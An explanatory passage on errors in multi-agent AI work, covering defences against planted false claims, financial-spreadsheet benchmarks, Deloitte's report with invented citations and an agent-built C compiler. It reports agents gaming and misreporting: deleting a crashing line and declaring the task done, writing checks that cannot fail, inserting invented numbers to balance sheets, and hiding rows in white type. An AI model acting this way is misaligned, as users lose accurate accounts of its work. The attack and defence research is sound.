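Xie and colleagues also built a defence that checks every message between agents. A language model splits the message into single claims, and a smaller model compares each one with a record of confirmed claims. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the software returns the message to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence and a request for a rewrite. After a fixed number of attempts, a circuit breaker removes the claim and lets the work continue.

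Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. The least strict mode of the defence forwards these claims with a warning label. The middle mode verifies those from influential agents, such as an orchestrator, and the strictest mode verifies them all. Xie and colleagues compared the three modes with a simple alternative in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it. They used both plain false claims and claims that an attacker had disguised.

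| Defence | Usable output without the false claim | Plain false claims only | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 83% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Label uncertain claims | 88% | 95% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Verify those from influential agents | 91% | 96% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Verify all uncertain claims | 93% | 95% | 57,610 | 218 |

The last two columns are averages per successful run. Much of the defence's advantage comes from the disguised claims. Plain claims are probably closer to honest mistakes, and self-review succeeded against them in 83% of runs. The defence's strictest mode did no better against plain claims than its lowest-token mode, though it used almost three times as many tokens. Results also varied between frameworks, and in one the lowest-token mode succeeded in only 58% of runs against one kind of disguised claim.

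Detecting false claims barely helped unless the software also blocked them. When the checks ran but blocking and rewriting were switched off, only 3% of runs ended without the false claim, compared with 2% of runs with no defence, and the checked runs used almost five times as many tokens as the undefended ones. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that agents that noticed a deviation did not fully remove the mistake behind it.

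The defence depends heavily on what it treats as confirmed. Xie and colleagues verified claims against a knowledge base they had built themselves, and few companies have one that covers next year's electricity prices. In a test on annotated claims, only 80% of those the smaller model approved followed from the evidence. If the old price entered the record as confirmed, the software would block the correct price for contradicting it.

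A simpler option is to keep each claim together with its source. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) describes a framework that passes on every claim with its support status, source, evidence and transmission history. If the web page's date were attached, the modelling agent could see that the electricity price was a year old. Wang and colleagues' annotations give this approach some support. Tracking sources was the most direct remedy in 20 of the 95 failed runs, more than any other control, mainly because a rule against storing unsourced claims would have rejected many fabrications. But a language model made these judgements from reading the traces, and nobody reran the jobs with such a rule.

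### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers who plant an error know where it started, and they can measure its effect by comparing the run with an otherwise identical one. This doesn't show them how often agents make such errors on their own. A planted claim may also be easier to notice than a natural one. If all the agents run on the same model, one agent's mistake may look plausible to the rest.

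Counting the agents that adopt an error is hard. In one experiment, three agents planned a trip after researchers had given the booking agent the wrong destination and the advisory agent the weather for the wrong month. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored the results because the original judge had penalised agents for pointing out a teammate's mistake. In the runs meant to be error-free, the booking agent's background material still named the wrong airport.

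Naturally occurring errors spread in a similar way. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents working in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the team committed to a confident estimate. In 74 of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, agents kept and reused mistaken information, and an error typically passed through five recorded steps before the failure became visible.

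Many natural errors begin as wrong decisions rather than false statements. Of the 95 that Wang and colleagues traced, 40 began as wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information, 25 as fabrications, and 10 as misread or overlooked observations. A record of sources could expose the outdated electricity price, but it would not show that the modelling agent had applied a correct price to the wrong months.

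## Financial models built by agents from scratch

The forecast in the warehouse job is a financial model, a spreadsheet that calculates a forecast, a valuation or a debt schedule from stated assumptions. Each assumption, such as next year's electricity price, has its own cell. Formulas use the assumptions to calculate intermediate results, such as monthly power costs, and then use those to calculate the requested figure, such as the lowest price per pallet that covers costs. When the electricity price changes, editing that one cell should update everything that depends on it.

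Models of a whole company usually contain three linked statements. The income statement records revenue, expenses and profit over a period, the balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on a given day, and the cash flow statement tracks cash coming in and going out. If the company pays a $100 power bill, profit and cash both fall by $100 and the balance sheet still balances. Other models build on these statements. For example, a discounted cash flow valuation estimates what a company is worth by converting its future cash into today's money, and a merger model estimates how an acquisition would change the buyer's earnings per share.

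A financial model has to keep working after its author hands it over. As Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) explain in *MBABench*, managers and then clients try out different assumptions in the finished workbook, often under time pressure, before deciding whether to buy a company and at what price.

A wrong model can look finished because a spreadsheet returns a number for almost any valid formula. Even a correct number doesn't prove that the formula is right. In one of Yen and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to add up the last four quarters at each date, but its window was off by one quarter. The quarters were so similar that the final answers were still correct. Comparing them with the correct answers could not have exposed the error, though the formula would give wrong answers once the quarters differed more.

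### The 179 contracts Barclays did not want

People made expensive spreadsheet mistakes long before agents did. In September 2008, Barclays was buying assets of Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that had just collapsed. According to Computerworld's *Excel error gives Barclays too much Lehman*, Barclays' law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, received a spreadsheet of contracts at 7:48 pm on 18 September and had to post it as a PDF on the bankruptcy court's website before midnight. The sheet had almost 1,000 rows, and some were hidden and marked "n", which meant Barclays did not want those contracts.

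The ABA Journal recounts that a first-year associate got the job of reformatting the file at about 11:30 pm. The associate did not know about the hidden rows and resized all rows at once. Finextra's *Excel error leaves Barclays with unwanted Lehman assets* describes how this made the hidden rows visible, but without the "n". The sale closed on 22 September with 179 unwanted contracts on the list. According to Above the Law's *The Case For Sleep* (2008), nobody caught the mistake until 1 October, and the law firm then had to ask the court for relief from the final sale order.

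No formula was wrong in this case, so checking the arithmetic would not have caught the error. The crucial information depended on a formatting convention that the next person in the chain did not know, and the finished PDF looked as complete as a correct one.

### How MBABench-2.0 grades a workbook

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can build financial models from the inputs alone. Finance experts wrote all 101 tasks in its benchmark, MBABench-2.0, from scratch. The longest task would take a modeller with at least three years' experience an estimated 33 hours. Each agent receives a workbook with instructions, assumptions and questions, along with house standards like those a firm gives its staff. It has to build the model and answer the questions with links to its own calculations.

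The comparison covers more than 20 agents. Each combines one of eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with one of four kinds of harness: the vendor's own web product, a coding tool, an Excel add-in or a simple harness the researchers built. The agents never see the 129 grading criteria, and 105 to 126 of these apply to any one task. Fixed rules decide 20 of the criteria, and an AI judge decides the rest. The judge's verdicts matched the experts' in 96% of cases.

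To pass, a workbook must answer every question correctly, and the agent must calculate every numerical answer in the workbook instead of typing it in. The workbook may fail only a few of the other criteria.

| Importance | Criteria | Violations allowed | Example of a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 12 | 1, but never a wrong answer | No fixed numbers inside formulas |
| Highly important | 41 | 2 | No hidden rows or columns |
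| Important | 52 | 3 | Negative numbers in parentheses |
| Not absolutely crucial | 24 | 2 | Zeros shown as dashes |

The allowance accounts for the judge sometimes reporting violations that do not exist. With it, a flawless workbook passes about 95% of the time. The judge misses real violations more often than it reports false ones, so Poeltl and colleagues treat the pass rate as an upper bound.

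The researchers also report a score, which is the weighted share of criteria a workbook meets. This score is easy to misread because an agent that returns the input file unchanged gets around 50%, even after the researchers reduced the weight of nine criteria that the file largely satisfies by itself. Many criteria concern structure and format, and the untouched file has no formula errors or hidden rows and already has labels and units for its assumptions.

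High scores are just as ambiguous, because the criterion that all answers are correct carries about 10% of the total weight. A workbook that meets every other criterion scores about 90% even if its valuation is wrong. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, averaged 90.1% at its highest reasoning setting, but that average alone doesn't show how many of its workbooks had the right answers.

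### What the best agents achieved

GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had the highest pass rate, at 16%. Many agents with weaker models or harnesses passed no tasks. When graded only on numerical accuracy, the best agent got every answer right in 59% of the tasks rated Medium or harder and in 45% of the Hard ones. The top agents solved most of the Easy tasks.

These figures are imprecise. Each agent attempted each task once, so chance could move the 16% by about seven percentage points in either direction. The 45% is nine workbooks out of only 20 Hard tasks.

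If the most accurate agent got at least 59% of all tasks right and passed at most 16%, then roughly three in four of its correct workbooks failed on other criteria. Whether accuracy or passing matters more depends on who uses the workbook. A bank that sends a model to a client needs one that passes. The warehouse company's coding agent can read the forecast whether or not negative numbers are in parentheses, so accuracy is closer to what the company needs. But some of the other criteria also affect later answers, such as whether the model still works when the start date changes.

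The 16% figure also doesn't show that agents are worse than people, because Poeltl and colleagues did not measure a human pass rate. They argue that such a rate would depend too much on the modellers' experience, their deadline and whether a colleague reviewed their work. The reference solutions can't serve as a human baseline either, because they were built to produce correct answers, not to meet the formatting rules.

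The same model got about as many tasks right in one commercial product as in another, but its pass rate changed drastically with the harness. The Excel add-ins, for instance, often left out sources for assumptions and notes on formulas. A company that switches products may therefore get similarly accurate numbers in a workbook that is harder to check.

### From the first day to the final value

The DayMonthYear task shows how an error spreads through a model. The agent has to forecast a company's three financial statements for each of the 3,653 days in a ten-year period. It then adds the days up into months and years, values the company from its monthly cash flows and answers 130 questions. No step is difficult by itself, but the task is rated Medium-Hard, and building the model is estimated to take about nine hours.

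Some costs in the task are given as a daily average but arise only from Monday to Friday. If such a cost averages $100 a day, the model must charge $140 each weekday to reach the weekly total of $700. Poeltl and colleagues describe the obvious mistake, in which an agent charges $100 each weekday and books only $500. The forecast then overstates the company's cash by $200 after one week and by about $104,000 on the last day, ignoring tax and interest.

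The balance sheet would not reveal this. The missing cost is absent from both profit and cash, so both sides are too high by the same amount. An expense that the agent deducts from profit but forgets to deduct from cash is much easier to find, because the balance sheet stops balancing on the day it occurs. Comparing months with days would not help either, since correct monthly totals of wrong daily figures are still wrong. (An agent that avoids the daily figures makes a different mistake. A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February, but dividing the year by twelve gives $3,041.67 for both.)

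The valuation then discounts the monthly cash flows to today's money, adds an estimate for all the years after the forecast, moves the result to the required date and deducts debt. Skipping a step still produces a believable number. For example, Excel's NPV function would give the value at the end of 2026, 201 days before the task's valuation date. At a discount rate of 8% a year, failing to adjust for those days would make the result about 4% too low.

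The discount rate itself depends on the answer. It is the weighted average cost of capital, or WACC, the average return that shareholders and lenders require:

WACC = E/(E + D) × r_E + D/(E + D) × r_D

E is the value of the shareholders' stake, D is the debt, r_E is the return that shareholders require, and r_D is the after-tax return that lenders require. The agent needs E to calculate the WACC, but it also needs the WACC to calculate E. The usual solution is to guess E, calculate the WACC, use it to calculate a new E, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

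Suppose a company has $40 million of debt and earns $9.12 million in cash every year forever, so its total value is $9.12 million divided by the WACC. Shareholders require a 10% return and lenders 4%. A first guess of $60 million for E, the shareholders' stake, gives a WACC of 7.6%, a total value of $120 million and therefore a new E of $80 million. Using $80 million raises the WACC to 8% and lowers E to $74 million. The next rounds give $75.5 million and $75.1 million, before E settles at $75.2 million. Poeltl and colleagues describe the mistake of stopping after the first round, which here means reporting $80 million and overstating the shareholders' stake by about 6%.

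If the weekday error affects a larger cost, one that averages $10,000 a day, the model leaves out about $1.04 million of costs a year and overstates yearly cash as $10.16 million instead of $9.12 million. Even if the agent repeats the calculation until it settles, E comes out at $85.6 million instead of $75.2 million, which is 14% too high. The balance sheet still balances, the monthly figures still match the daily ones, and the WACC is still consistent with the value, so these checks don't catch the error.

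Only one agent, Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork, answered all 130 questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol in its Excel add-in made errors in the WACC loop and in the daily balance sheet, which put its cash off by about $47 million. Kimi K3 in the researchers' harness built a model of 120 months instead of a daily one. When asked how much cash had moved through the share capital accounts, seven agents gave the accounts' balance, 933.6 million, instead of the correct answer, 26.4 million.

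Fable 5.1 didn't pass either, because its workbook had two violations in the top category, where the rule allows one. Its dates and ten-year horizon were fixed, and it broke when key inputs changed substantially.

### Why the answers were wrong

Poeltl and colleagues examined every attempt with a wrong answer and assigned it a main cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying the full monthly salary twice a month on a two-weekly schedule |
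| Lack of professional judgment | 28% | Comparing actual with budgeted gross profit although only the actual figure includes other operating income |
| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Implementation errors | 11% | Modelling 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense checks | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

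The mix of errors depends heavily on the model. Among the twelve agents that ran on Claude or GPT models, misreadings and poor judgment accounted for 85% of the faulty attempts, and errors in building or delivering the workbook for 13%. Among the eight agents that ran on Gemini, Grok, Kimi or Qwen models, the shares were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer building and delivery errors, but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgment.

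This makes the remaining errors harder for a company to find. A short program can detect a blank answer cell or a formula that shows #NAME?, Excel's message for a function it doesn't recognise. But if an agent builds a model that pays monthly salaries twice a month, an employee on $60,000 a year costs $120,000 in the model, and every formula works. Someone has to compare the payroll with the contracts or reread the instructions to notice the error. As AI models improve, fewer workbooks are wrong, but a larger share of the wrong ones contain silent failures.

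A second agent may not catch a misreading, because it can misread the same sentence in the same way. Seven agents reported the same wrong figure, 933.6 million, so a vote among them would not have caught the error. The wording of the question may be part of the cause when so many agents make the same mistake, although the researchers had repeatedly revised the instructions to remove ambiguities. Companies rarely revise their instructions that carefully, so misreadings could be more common there than in the benchmark.

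Poor judgment is harder to prevent with better instructions. In one task, agents repaid debt only from available cash and left a committed credit line unused. An experienced modeller would have known to use the credit line without being told. The warehouse company could write down rules like this, but it would have to know in advance which ones its agents don't know.

### Workbooks that do not recalculate

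An agent can also do all the calculations correctly outside the spreadsheet and paste in the results. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, all older than the best ones in MBABench-2.0, 100 tasks typical of a junior investment banker's work. One task asked for a merger model of the software company Datadog buying its competitor PagerDuty, paid for in cash, in shares or half and half. The agent, running on GPT-5.4, did the arithmetic in a Python script and wrote only the results into the workbook. It had written a function for inserting Excel formulas but never used it. If a banker had changed the purchase price, none of the results would have updated. The workbook scored 22 out of 100.

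Frozen numbers are especially risky when nobody reads the workbook. If the warehouse company's forecast contains them, its prices may be right at first. But when the research agent enters a new electricity price months later, the forecast will stay the same and the website will keep quoting the old prices. A simple program can test for this by changing one assumption, recalculating the workbook and checking whether the result changes.

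Newer agents seldom freeze the whole model, but many freeze part of it. On DayMonthYear, 11 of the 14 agents outside the researchers' own harness built a fixed timeline that needs manual work if the forecast starts later or runs longer. On harder tasks, agents also packed their logic into long nested formulas. Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork solved one Hard task correctly, but it used nested formulas across roughly 150,000 cells, which few people could review in a reasonable time.

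The traces from Lau and colleagues also show how agents turn reported errors into silent failures. One agent needed five company filings for an overview of bonds, and four of the downloads failed. The error message named a tool that would list the available filings. The agent had used that tool before, but it repeated the same four requests, got the same errors and delivered an overview based on one filing. Another agent's script crashed because it called a command that does not exist. The agent deleted the line and declared the task complete. The most common pattern, at 41% of the coded failures, was to invent a plausible command, remove the symptom and skip the final inspection. In both cases the harness had reported the problem clearly, but the person receiving the file would have seen no sign of it.

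Some errors can leave profit unchanged but make other figures wrong. In another merger model, the agent added $75 million of cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting them from expenses. This overstates the combined company's revenue by $75 million and makes any forecast based on revenue wrong too.

GPT-5.4 was the best of the nine models and produced acceptable work in 16% of tasks. Work counts as acceptable if its score typically corresponds to bankers saying it needs no more than light edits. The bankers rated none of the agents' work as ready to send, and only 2% of GPT-5.4's deliverables met every criterion they considered critical. The top result in MBABench-2.0 was also 16%, but this is a coincidence because the tasks, models and pass rules differ.

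### Checks that cannot fail

Nearly every agent in MBABench-2.0 added a sheet of automatic checks to its workbook, usually with a master flag that summarises them. This is good practice among human modellers, but many of the agents' checks confirm only that the workbook is internally consistent.

In a task called TheLiquidityEngine, GPT-6 Astra forecast each figure as the average of the past five years. It then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those five years, which an average always does. Suppose the warehouse company paid 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 cents per kilowatt-hour over five years. The forecast is 12 cents and the check passes. If the research agent types 140 instead of 14, the forecast becomes 37.2 cents, and the check still passes because 37.2 lies between 10 and 140.

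The master flag can fail in a similar way. Grok 4.6 built one with this formula:

IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30, "FAIL")=0, "OK", "FAIL")

One workbook's summary flag uses COUNTIF to count the cells that contain "FAIL" among 24 checks, and shows "OK" if there are none. A broken check returns an error value such as #VALUE!, which this formula doesn't count, so the flag would show "OK" even if all 24 checks were broken. In dozens of workbooks from several agents, Poeltl and colleagues found flags that stayed at "OK" despite broken checks. A safer formula would count the cells that contain "OK" and require all 24.

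Other flags failed for different reasons. In one workbook by Claude Opus 5, the summary showed all checks as passed while the debt calculation was full of #NAME? errors. A false "OK" can do more harm than a missing check because it gives a person or agent a reason not to look further. In the warehouse fleet, the coding agent might have instructions to use the forecast whenever the flag is green.

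A useful sense check needs a figure from outside the financial model. The company could compare forecast power costs with last year's electricity bill, which would immediately expose a price of 37.2 cents as wrong. Fable 5.1 was the most likely to compare results such as profit margins with outside ranges, although it sometimes derived those ranges from the financial model's own inputs. GPT-6 Astra compared its results only with other figures in the same workbook and often wrote that no external benchmark existed.

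Missing sense checks caused only 2% of the faulty attempts, but such checks could have caught more errors than that. The researchers classified each error by its origin, even if a check could have caught it later. For example, they classified the doubled salaries as a misreading, though comparing them with actual payroll would have exposed the error.

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents defeated the checks in their models. A difference between the two sides of a balance sheet warns that something is missing, but several times agents removed the difference by inserting an implausible, invented number. One agent needed a table of results under different assumptions. Instead of using Excel's built-in function, it imitated the function with about 88 hidden, unlabelled rows in white type. Anyone who reformatted that workbook could unhide the rows without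 realising it, as the associate did with the Lehman list.

### Agents and human modellers on the same tasks

FrontierFinance compares agents with human professionals, which MBABench-2.0 does not. Krumdick and colleagues, most of them at S&P Global and its subsidiary Kensho, wrote 25 tasks that require a complete financial model of a real company. Professionals with two to five years' experience did ten of the tasks, as did GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both models are considerably older than those in MBABench-2.0. People and agents received the same instructions and could see how the graders would award points.

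| Average over ten tasks | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Hours per task | 18.3 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Models quicker to rebuild than to repair | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The average gap of six points between the experts and GPT-5.4 could be chance, because there were only ten tasks and the difference varied by more than that from task to task. GPT-5.4 scored higher than the experts on three tasks, including a model of the drug company Merck, but 28 points lower on the cloud company Rackspace. The 15-point gap between the experts and Opus 4.6 is less likely to be chance. However, a finance expert graded the human models, while trained data annotators graded the agents' models under an analyst's supervision.

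The human experts took between 6.5 and 35 hours. They were unpaid, could not use their normal plug-ins and had to follow a grading scheme someone else wrote, which probably slowed them down. But the agents were about twenty times faster, and no plausible correction for these conditions would close that gap.

People and agents also made different mistakes. The experts built mechanically sound workbooks, with correctly linked formulas that a colleague could follow, but their judgment was weaker. Some extended a short historical average into the future despite a visible trend, or kept costs at a fixed percentage of sales without giving a reason. The agents were good at finding information in company filings and explaining their reasoning, but they linked forecasts to the wrong periods, replaced formulas with fixed values and mishandled circular calculations.

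The number of models that need rebuilding matters more to a company than the average score. If the company rebuilds two in ten by hand at 18.3 hours each, it spends about 3.7 hours per model, averaged over all ten, and still keeps most of the time saved. If it rebuilds six in ten, it spends about 11 hours per model. Both figures assume that someone has identified the models that are beyond repair. If nobody opens the workbooks, the company saves all 18.3 hours per model but uses the unusable models along with the rest.

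## Consultancy reports with invented sources

The warehouse company's forecast depends on what its research agent reports. Anyone with the workbook can recalculate the forecast, but checking a research report requires looking up each source. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report with invented sources. A chatbot produced the errors, not a fleet of agents, but the case is useful because the government released much of the correspondence, which shows how the errors got past both Deloitte and the government.

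### The commission and the errors

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte had to check whether the system followed the law. The government paid A$440,000 (about US$290,000), according to the news agency AP. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025, and DEWR published it that month.

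Three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of broken links in eleven footnotes, according to emails that DEWR (2025) later released. Checking links could not expose the invented books and articles, because their citations had no links.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the invented references and alerted the media. On 22 August, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked DEWR about four works. Two were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that they did not exist. The report cited one of them in six footnotes, each with its own page range, such as 47–9 or 122–5. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams apparently did not exist either, and an article by Terry Carney had the wrong title.

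Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and the reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation from a judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case about Robodebt, the government's automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The quotation isn't in the court's orders. Deloitte had attributed it to paragraphs 25 and 26, which the orders don't contain, and had given the citation of an unrelated migration case.

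### What the chatbot did

Deloitte (2025) explained the cause in a letter to the Department of Finance. DEWR had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's code. But at the end of the review, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and the firm's own chatbot, MyAssist, for two publishing tasks: shortening a summary of the *Amato* case and completing draft citations for a list of sources in the required style. MyAssist ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both long outdated.

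According to the letter, staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. But in an October apology, Deloitte's chief executive wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

The explanation fits some of the errors well. The original report cited a speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" at an Australian legal forum on 15 September 2014. The corrected version, Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), cites a speech that Justice Melissa Perry gave in Cambridge on the same day, so the chatbot may have garbled a real entry. The explanation fits the Adams article less well, because a complete source list should have contained the right work, but Deloitte replaced an article about social security with one about the structure of the Information Commissioner's office.

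In a letter of 8 September, DEWR (2025) complained that Deloitte had never told it AI had caused the errors. It asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

### The corrected version

DEWR published the corrected report on 3 October, with a disclosure of AI use that Deloitte had added to the methodology. According to the firm's list of changes, the disclosure covered the code analysis that DEWR had agreed to, but not the two publishing tasks that had caused the errors.

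Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte AI Scandal* that the new version introduced more citation errors, and that two academics questioned whether the citations of their work were relevant. One added footnote dates the proceedings of a 2021 conference to 2001. DEWR replaced the report again in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

One footnote illustrates the academics' concern. The corrected report says the rule of law requires that officials can trace a program's rules back to legislation, and it cites five works in support. The corresponding footnote in the original report cited only the invented book, so the claim can't have been based on the source given for it.

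Deloitte maintains that the errors did not affect its findings. This is plausible for the technical findings, which rest on interviews and on a comparison of 368 business rules with the system's code. But DEWR's worry about the report's credibility also seems justified, because the interview records are not public. Outside readers have to trust them and could check only the published sources.

### How many citations were wrong

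DEWR's files contain a footnote-by-footnote check of the original report. Of its 140 entries, the checker marked 94 as accurate and 46 as needing review. Many of the 46 had minor faults, such as a misspelled name or a wrong year. For 23 entries, the checker could not find the cited source or legal provision. Someone checking ten entries at random would have had about an 84% chance of picking at least one of those 23.

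The check was unreliable too. The checker flagged a wrong report number in three footnotes but accepted the same wrong number in two others. The checker also could not find the details of an Act of Parliament that the check of a companion document had marked as accurate. A failed search is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that a source is invented.

These figures describe one report and are weak evidence about research agents, which search for sources themselves. An agent with a real page open has less need to invent a source, but it can still misread the page or fill in missing information, as some agents did in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced.

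### Later cases

In October 2026, a year after Deloitte's apology, Western Australia asked the firm for a refund over another report, on universities. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes fake references and wrong sums in it. Checking the references would not have caught the wrong sums. "AI-aided" could mean that Deloitte used a chatbot or an agent.

The stakes were higher in a US case from the same year. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services required organisations with grants for preventing teen pregnancy to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how the healthy body works. The department gave seven citations in support. Some organisations and counties sued, and a lawyer for them looked up the citations. Two of the articles did not exist. Three citations named real authors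 but journals that had never published the work, and the authors' real articles did not support the department's claims. For example, the department had cited a study of sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners as evidence about adolescents' decisions.

By law, three quarters of the programme's money goes to copying approaches that rigorous studies have shown to work. Deloitte's technical findings could stand without the invented book, but the department needed evidence to meet this condition. The judge called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The judge inferred this from the pattern of errors, which doesn't establish whether the department used a chatbot, an agent or no AI.

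Reports can also contain invented facts without citing invented sources. The consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in June 2026, about eight months after publishing it. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations had disputed the report's descriptions of how they used AI, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* (Constantin, 2026). GPTZero, a firm that detects AI-written text, attributed the errors to AI.

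Outsiders with expert knowledge or a direct interest found the errors in the first Deloitte report, the health department's notices and the KPMG report. A market study that a company commissions for its own use rarely has such readers, so similar errors in one could easily go unnoticed.

### From a source to a recommendation

The *Amato* quotation shows how a source can change before it reaches the reader. The parties ended the case in 2019 with short consent orders, to which the judge attached notes. Deloitte's team had a summary of the case, which a chatbot shortened. At some point, the orders became a 2021 judgment, and one footnote in the report cites its paragraphs 47 to 50. The report used the case to argue that automated decisions need a firm basis in law, which is also the theme of its main findings. It put the words attributed to the judge in quotation marks and gave exact paragraph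 numbers, so readers could not tell from the page that the quotation wasn't real.

A fleet could do the same to a number. Suppose the warehouse company's research agent finds a forecast that electricity prices will rise by 2% to 12%, depending on gas supplies, and summarises it as 7%. The modelling agent enters 7%, and the coding agent bases the quotes on the result. For a current power bill of $1 million, the forecast gave a range of $1.02 million to $1.12 million, but the spreadsheet contains only $1.07 million. The spreadsheet would look the same if the research agent had invented the forecast. Once the number is in a cell, other agents may treat it as established, as in the experiments with planted false statements.

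### What a machine can check

Software can do part of the checking, but its usefulness declines as the questions move from the reference to the argument.

| Question | Who can answer it | Error it would expose | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Software | The invented book by Crawford | A real but irrelevant work |
| Do the author, title, journal and date match? | Software | The wrong title of Carney's article | A correct reference to a work nobody has read |
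| Does the quotation appear where the reference places it? | Software with access to the full text | The *Amato* quotation | A false paraphrase |
| Does the source support the sentence? | Software can flag doubts, but a person may have to decide | The study of adults cited as evidence about adolescents | A one-sided choice of sources |
| Does the evidence justify the recommendation? | A person who knows the subject | A funding rule that lacks the proof the law requires | Errors of judgment |

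A program checks whether a source exists by extracting the reference, searching library catalogues or court databases for it, and comparing the details. This works well for books, journal articles and judgments, but badly for old factsheets, unpublished briefs and interview records. The program checks quotations by searching the source's text for the quoted words.

Removing the quotation marks can defeat the quotation check. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a court filing did not exist. The lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. A search would have found the cases, which were real, and the corrected filing no longer contained any quotations to check. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500.

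Checking whether a source supports a sentence is harder to automate. A language model can compare the two, but it may approve claims that don't follow from the evidence, as the one in Xie and colleagues' defence did. Some cases are also open to dispute. Deloitte cited Carney to support building the welfare system from separate modules. The journalist objected that Carney's article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Deloitte answered that modules would allow more individual treatment and called the conflict "largely academic". Both descriptions of the article could be accurate, and a reader would need to understand both the article and the recommendation to decide whether the first supports the second.

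Existence checks can make a report worse if agents aim only to pass them. In a fleet, a checking agent might reject every reference it can't find, and a writing agent might substitute real works until the list passes. The report would then cite real sources for claims that nobody had reconsidered, which is what the academics suspected of Deloitte's corrected report. A better rule would be to delete the claim along with its source and restore the claim only after finding a passage that supports it.

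A company also has to know that the check took place. *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that a legal AI platform was connected to the firm's Westlaw database and checked citations. The platform did not check them, and nonexistent authorities appeared in eight court filings. A log of each source the software opened and the passage it matched would have let the lawyer see that no check had taken place.

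## Software that no person has read

The last agent in the warehouse job writes the pricing tool. An employee could check the tool by reading its code, but agents write code much faster than people can read it, and some teams no longer read it. They rely on tests and other agents instead, and mathematical proofs have recently become a third option.

### A compiler by 16 agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the C language into instructions a processor can run. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had no internet access. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Their compiler passed 99% of the tests in most standard collections and could build a working copy of Linux for three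 types of processor.

The team had no orchestrator, and each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent wrote a text file with the task's name into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that kept their copies in step, forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted the text file. The harness then started a new session with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents had to keep notes on their progress and failed approaches.

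This worked while there were hundreds of failing tests to divide up, and later while each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because compiling the kernel is in effect a single task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one.

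### GCC as a test oracle

Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a test oracle (an independent source of correct answers). A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files from the agents' compiler. If it failed, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, which narrowed down where the bug was.

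Suppose the kernel has 1,000 files and the agents' compiler mistranslates 20 of them. If the compiler handles all 1,000, the kernel fails and nobody knows which files are responsible. If each agent tests its own random 50 files, it gets one bad file on average, and two agents rarely get the same one. Repeatedly halving the 50 isolates a single bad file in about six more attempts.

Random samples are much worse at finding files that fail only in combination. In this example, a sample of 50 files includes a given pair about once in 400 tries. Carlini ran into such pairs and needed another search method to identify them.

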